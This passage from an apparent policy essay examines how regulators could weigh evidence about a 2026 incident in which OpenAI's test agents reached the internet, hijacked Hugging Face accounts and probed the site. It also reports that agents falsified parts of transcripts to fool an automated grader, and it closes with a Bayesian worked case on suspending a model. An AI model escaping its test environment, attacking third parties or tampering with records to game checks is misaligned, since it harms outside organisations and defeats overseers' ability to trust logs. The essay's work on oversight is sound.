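A lower standard of proof would not have helped officials before the attack, because they had no evidence to apply it to. OpenAI's staff had enough evidence to justify an inspection in late May, more than six weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. There was also evidence outside the company. According to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), published in September, researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May.

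Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the decision on 27 June, which looks worse now than it may have then. Security tools raise many alerts, and most turn out not to matter. But the May observations would have made this one much more alarming, and OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. A company can hold enough evidence to justify an inspection even if no one there has all of it.

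Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model had attacked it, but that the agents seemed to be running on software built for security research. That was too vague to single out OpenAI, but it gave officials good reason to ask every frontier developer whether any of its test agents had reached the internet. Under *Morton Salt*, an agency can ask this without suspecting anyone in particular. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). If a regulator had asked on 16 July, OpenAI might have checked its agents sooner.

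The danger was shrinking by the time the proof was strong. OpenAI stopped the test, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models that did most of the damage. Officials who ordered a halt in August could easily have proved what happened in July, but might have struggled to show that the danger remained. They would still have been right to check, because on 29 July OpenAI found another version of the model that it had missed, and shut that down too.

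GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, also took part in the attack. But the version involved had reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the public version was much less likely to behave this way. Those experiments were preliminary and the company had an interest in the result, so an independent test would be justified. Without one, the attack was weak evidence for suspending the public version.

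The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing might cover a breach like this one, though the government could argue that Hugging Face never agreed to take part. Europe's incident-reporting rules may not apply to the internal model that carried out most of the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### What the logs and reports could show

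Logs are usually the best evidence of what a system did, as long as the system couldn't change them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale. The agents did this to fool the automated grader, and there is little sign that they were trying to fool people. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering the company observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. A judge would need to know which copy the evidence came from, and a law that requires developers to keep logs should require a copy that the model cannot access.

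Logs can also be too long for anyone to read. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and used an AI model to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than days. Regulators will have to do the same and should check a sample of the AI's conclusions against the original entries.

Incident reports tend to establish what happened before they establish why. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". A week later it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. An official who had relied on the first description might have rushed to stop a launch that OpenAI was not planning. In its first account, OpenAI also said that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that it was mainly to learn how the grader worked.

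Congress had little more than early reports. On 31 July, the two leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). The footnotes in their letter cite only OpenAI's announcement and press articles.

Independent reviewers make a report more reliable, but only on the questions they are free to examine. Wijk and Cotra work at the AI testing group METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unedited transcripts. They had six days on its premises. The company could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that they had disclosed any important removals. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*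 (2026). Their work is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI should have acted in May or June.

METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. A provisional order that lapses after 45 days could therefore expire before the investigation ends. Officials should first establish whether the danger is still there and leave the causes until later.

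### Whistleblowers and secret intelligence

Someone on the OpenAI team that noticed the forbidden internet access in May could have warned a regulator. As with the anonymous letter in *Illinois v. Gates*, details that officials can check would matter more than the writer's sincerity, because a sincere engineer may know only one team's results and a resentful one may be right. Officials should ask how often employees would send the same warning about a harmless model. They should also find out how the writer knows, because five employees repeating the same rumour count as one source.

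Intelligence agencies can learn things that no test will reveal, such as who is trying to use a model and why. But very few people can check their work, and repetition can make one source look like many. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US agencies were confident that the country had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Nearly all their information came from one defector, code-named Curveball, whose claims filled almost a hundred intelligence reports. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that he had made up the claims.

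A judge who examines secret evidence for a claim about an AI model should ask how many original sources the evidence has and whether an ordinary test could confirm the claim. For example, if an agency believes that a model can break into a certain kind of system, outside testers can often check that without learning how the agency found out.

### A worked case

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 similar AI models. From past inspections, it believes that five of them have a flaw that lets a novice get enough help to grow a dangerous pathogen. Before it knows anything else about one of these models, called Heron, it puts the probability that Heron has the flaw at 5%. The regulator then gets three pieces of evidence, one after another.

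The arithmetic is easier with odds, which are the probability that the flaw exists divided by the probability that it does not. Heron starts at 5/95, or about 0.053. For each new piece of evidence,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

and the probability is the odds divided by (1 + the odds).

First, an outside laboratory raises an alert after a quick screening test. The test flags 40% of flawed models and 4% of sound ones, so its likelihood ratio is 10. The alert raises the odds that Heron is flawed to 0.53, a probability of 34%. Counting gives the same answer, because the test would flag two of the five flawed models and about four of the 95 sound ones, so about a third of the flagged models are flawed. Officials would be badly wrong to read the ratio of 10 as meaning that Heron was ten times more likely to be flawed than sound, but a 34% probability is enough for an inspection.

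The inspectors then find logs of long, detailed answers to worrying questions. They would expect to find such logs for 60% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones, because students and researchers ask worrying questions too. The ratio is 3, so the probability that the model is flawed rises to 61%.

Finally, a second laboratory tests Heron with its own staff and questions. It would confirm the flaw in 80% of flawed models and wrongly report the flaw in 20% of sound models. The ratio is 80/20, or 4, if the laboratory confirms the flaw, and 20/80, or 0.25, if it does not.

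| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of the flaw | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.053 | 5% | Routine inspection only |
| Alert | 10 | 0.53 | 34% | Inspection for cause |
| Logs | 3 | 1.58 | 61% | Throttling or a provisional suspension |
| Second laboratory confirms the flaw | 4 | 6.32 | 86% | A halt, even under clear and convincing evidence |
| Second laboratory finds no flaw | 0.25 | 0.39 | 28% | An end to the suspension |

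The last two rows are alternatives, and both start from 61%. At 61%, the chance that the second laboratory will confirm the flaw is about 57%. Confirmation would justify a halt, and failure to confirm would end the suspension, so officials should order the second test no later than the day they suspend the model.

A 28% chance of a serious flaw could still justify a limit on Heron's users, but it could no longer justify keeping Heron offline. Officials should lift the suspension before it expires.

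### When the arithmetic misleads

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the three pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that no hidden connection would make them agree anyway. Suppose the worrying questions in Heron's logs came from the first laboratory's own testers. They would appear in the logs whether or not the model was flawed, so their ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 34%. Confirmation by the second laboratory would then raise it to 68%, enough for a preponderance of the evidence but short of the roughly 75% that judges associate with clear and convincing evidence.

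Or suppose the second laboratory borrowed the first one's questions and marking guide. If the guide classifies harmless textbook material as dangerous, both laboratories will make the same mistake. The second result might then have a ratio of only 1.5, which would bring the probability to 70%. If both problems occurred, the probability would be 44%, despite three apparently separate pieces of evidence.

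Officials can guard against this by asking how much more likely each new piece of evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not, given the evidence they already have. In Heron's case, the inspectors should remove the laboratory's accounts from the logs before they count anything. The second laboratory should write its own questions before it sees the first laboratory's results.

The prior probability matters just as much. Suppose it is only 0.5%, because one comparable model in 200 has the flaw. The same alert then raises the probability to 5%, the logs raise it to 13% and the second laboratory's confirmation raises it to 38%. Evidence that justified a halt in the earlier example supports little more than an inspection or a throttle here.

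The three ratios multiply to 120. Clear and convincing evidence, taken as 75%, requires odds of 3 to 1, so Heron's halt is justified only if the prior odds are at least 3/120, which means about one in 41 comparable models must have the flaw. The developer would argue that such flaws are rarer than that, the government would argue that they are more common, and neither would have much data to support its claim.

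Routine inspections could supply some of the data needed to estimate how common a flaw is. Inspectors who choose developers under a neutral plan will find roughly the true proportion of flawed models, whereas those who visit only suspicious developers will overestimate it. The regulator should publish its estimate for each kind of model before an alert arrives, so that nobody can choose a prior to suit the case.

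Laboratories can estimate the likelihood ratios by running their tests on models they already understand, including some they have deliberately made flawed. The estimates will be rough because there are so few frontier models. If the alert's ratio were 5 instead of 10, Heron would end at 76%, only just enough to meet the clear and convincing evidence standard. Whoever decides on the halt should therefore see the calculation done with the lowest plausible ratios and prior as well as with the best estimates.
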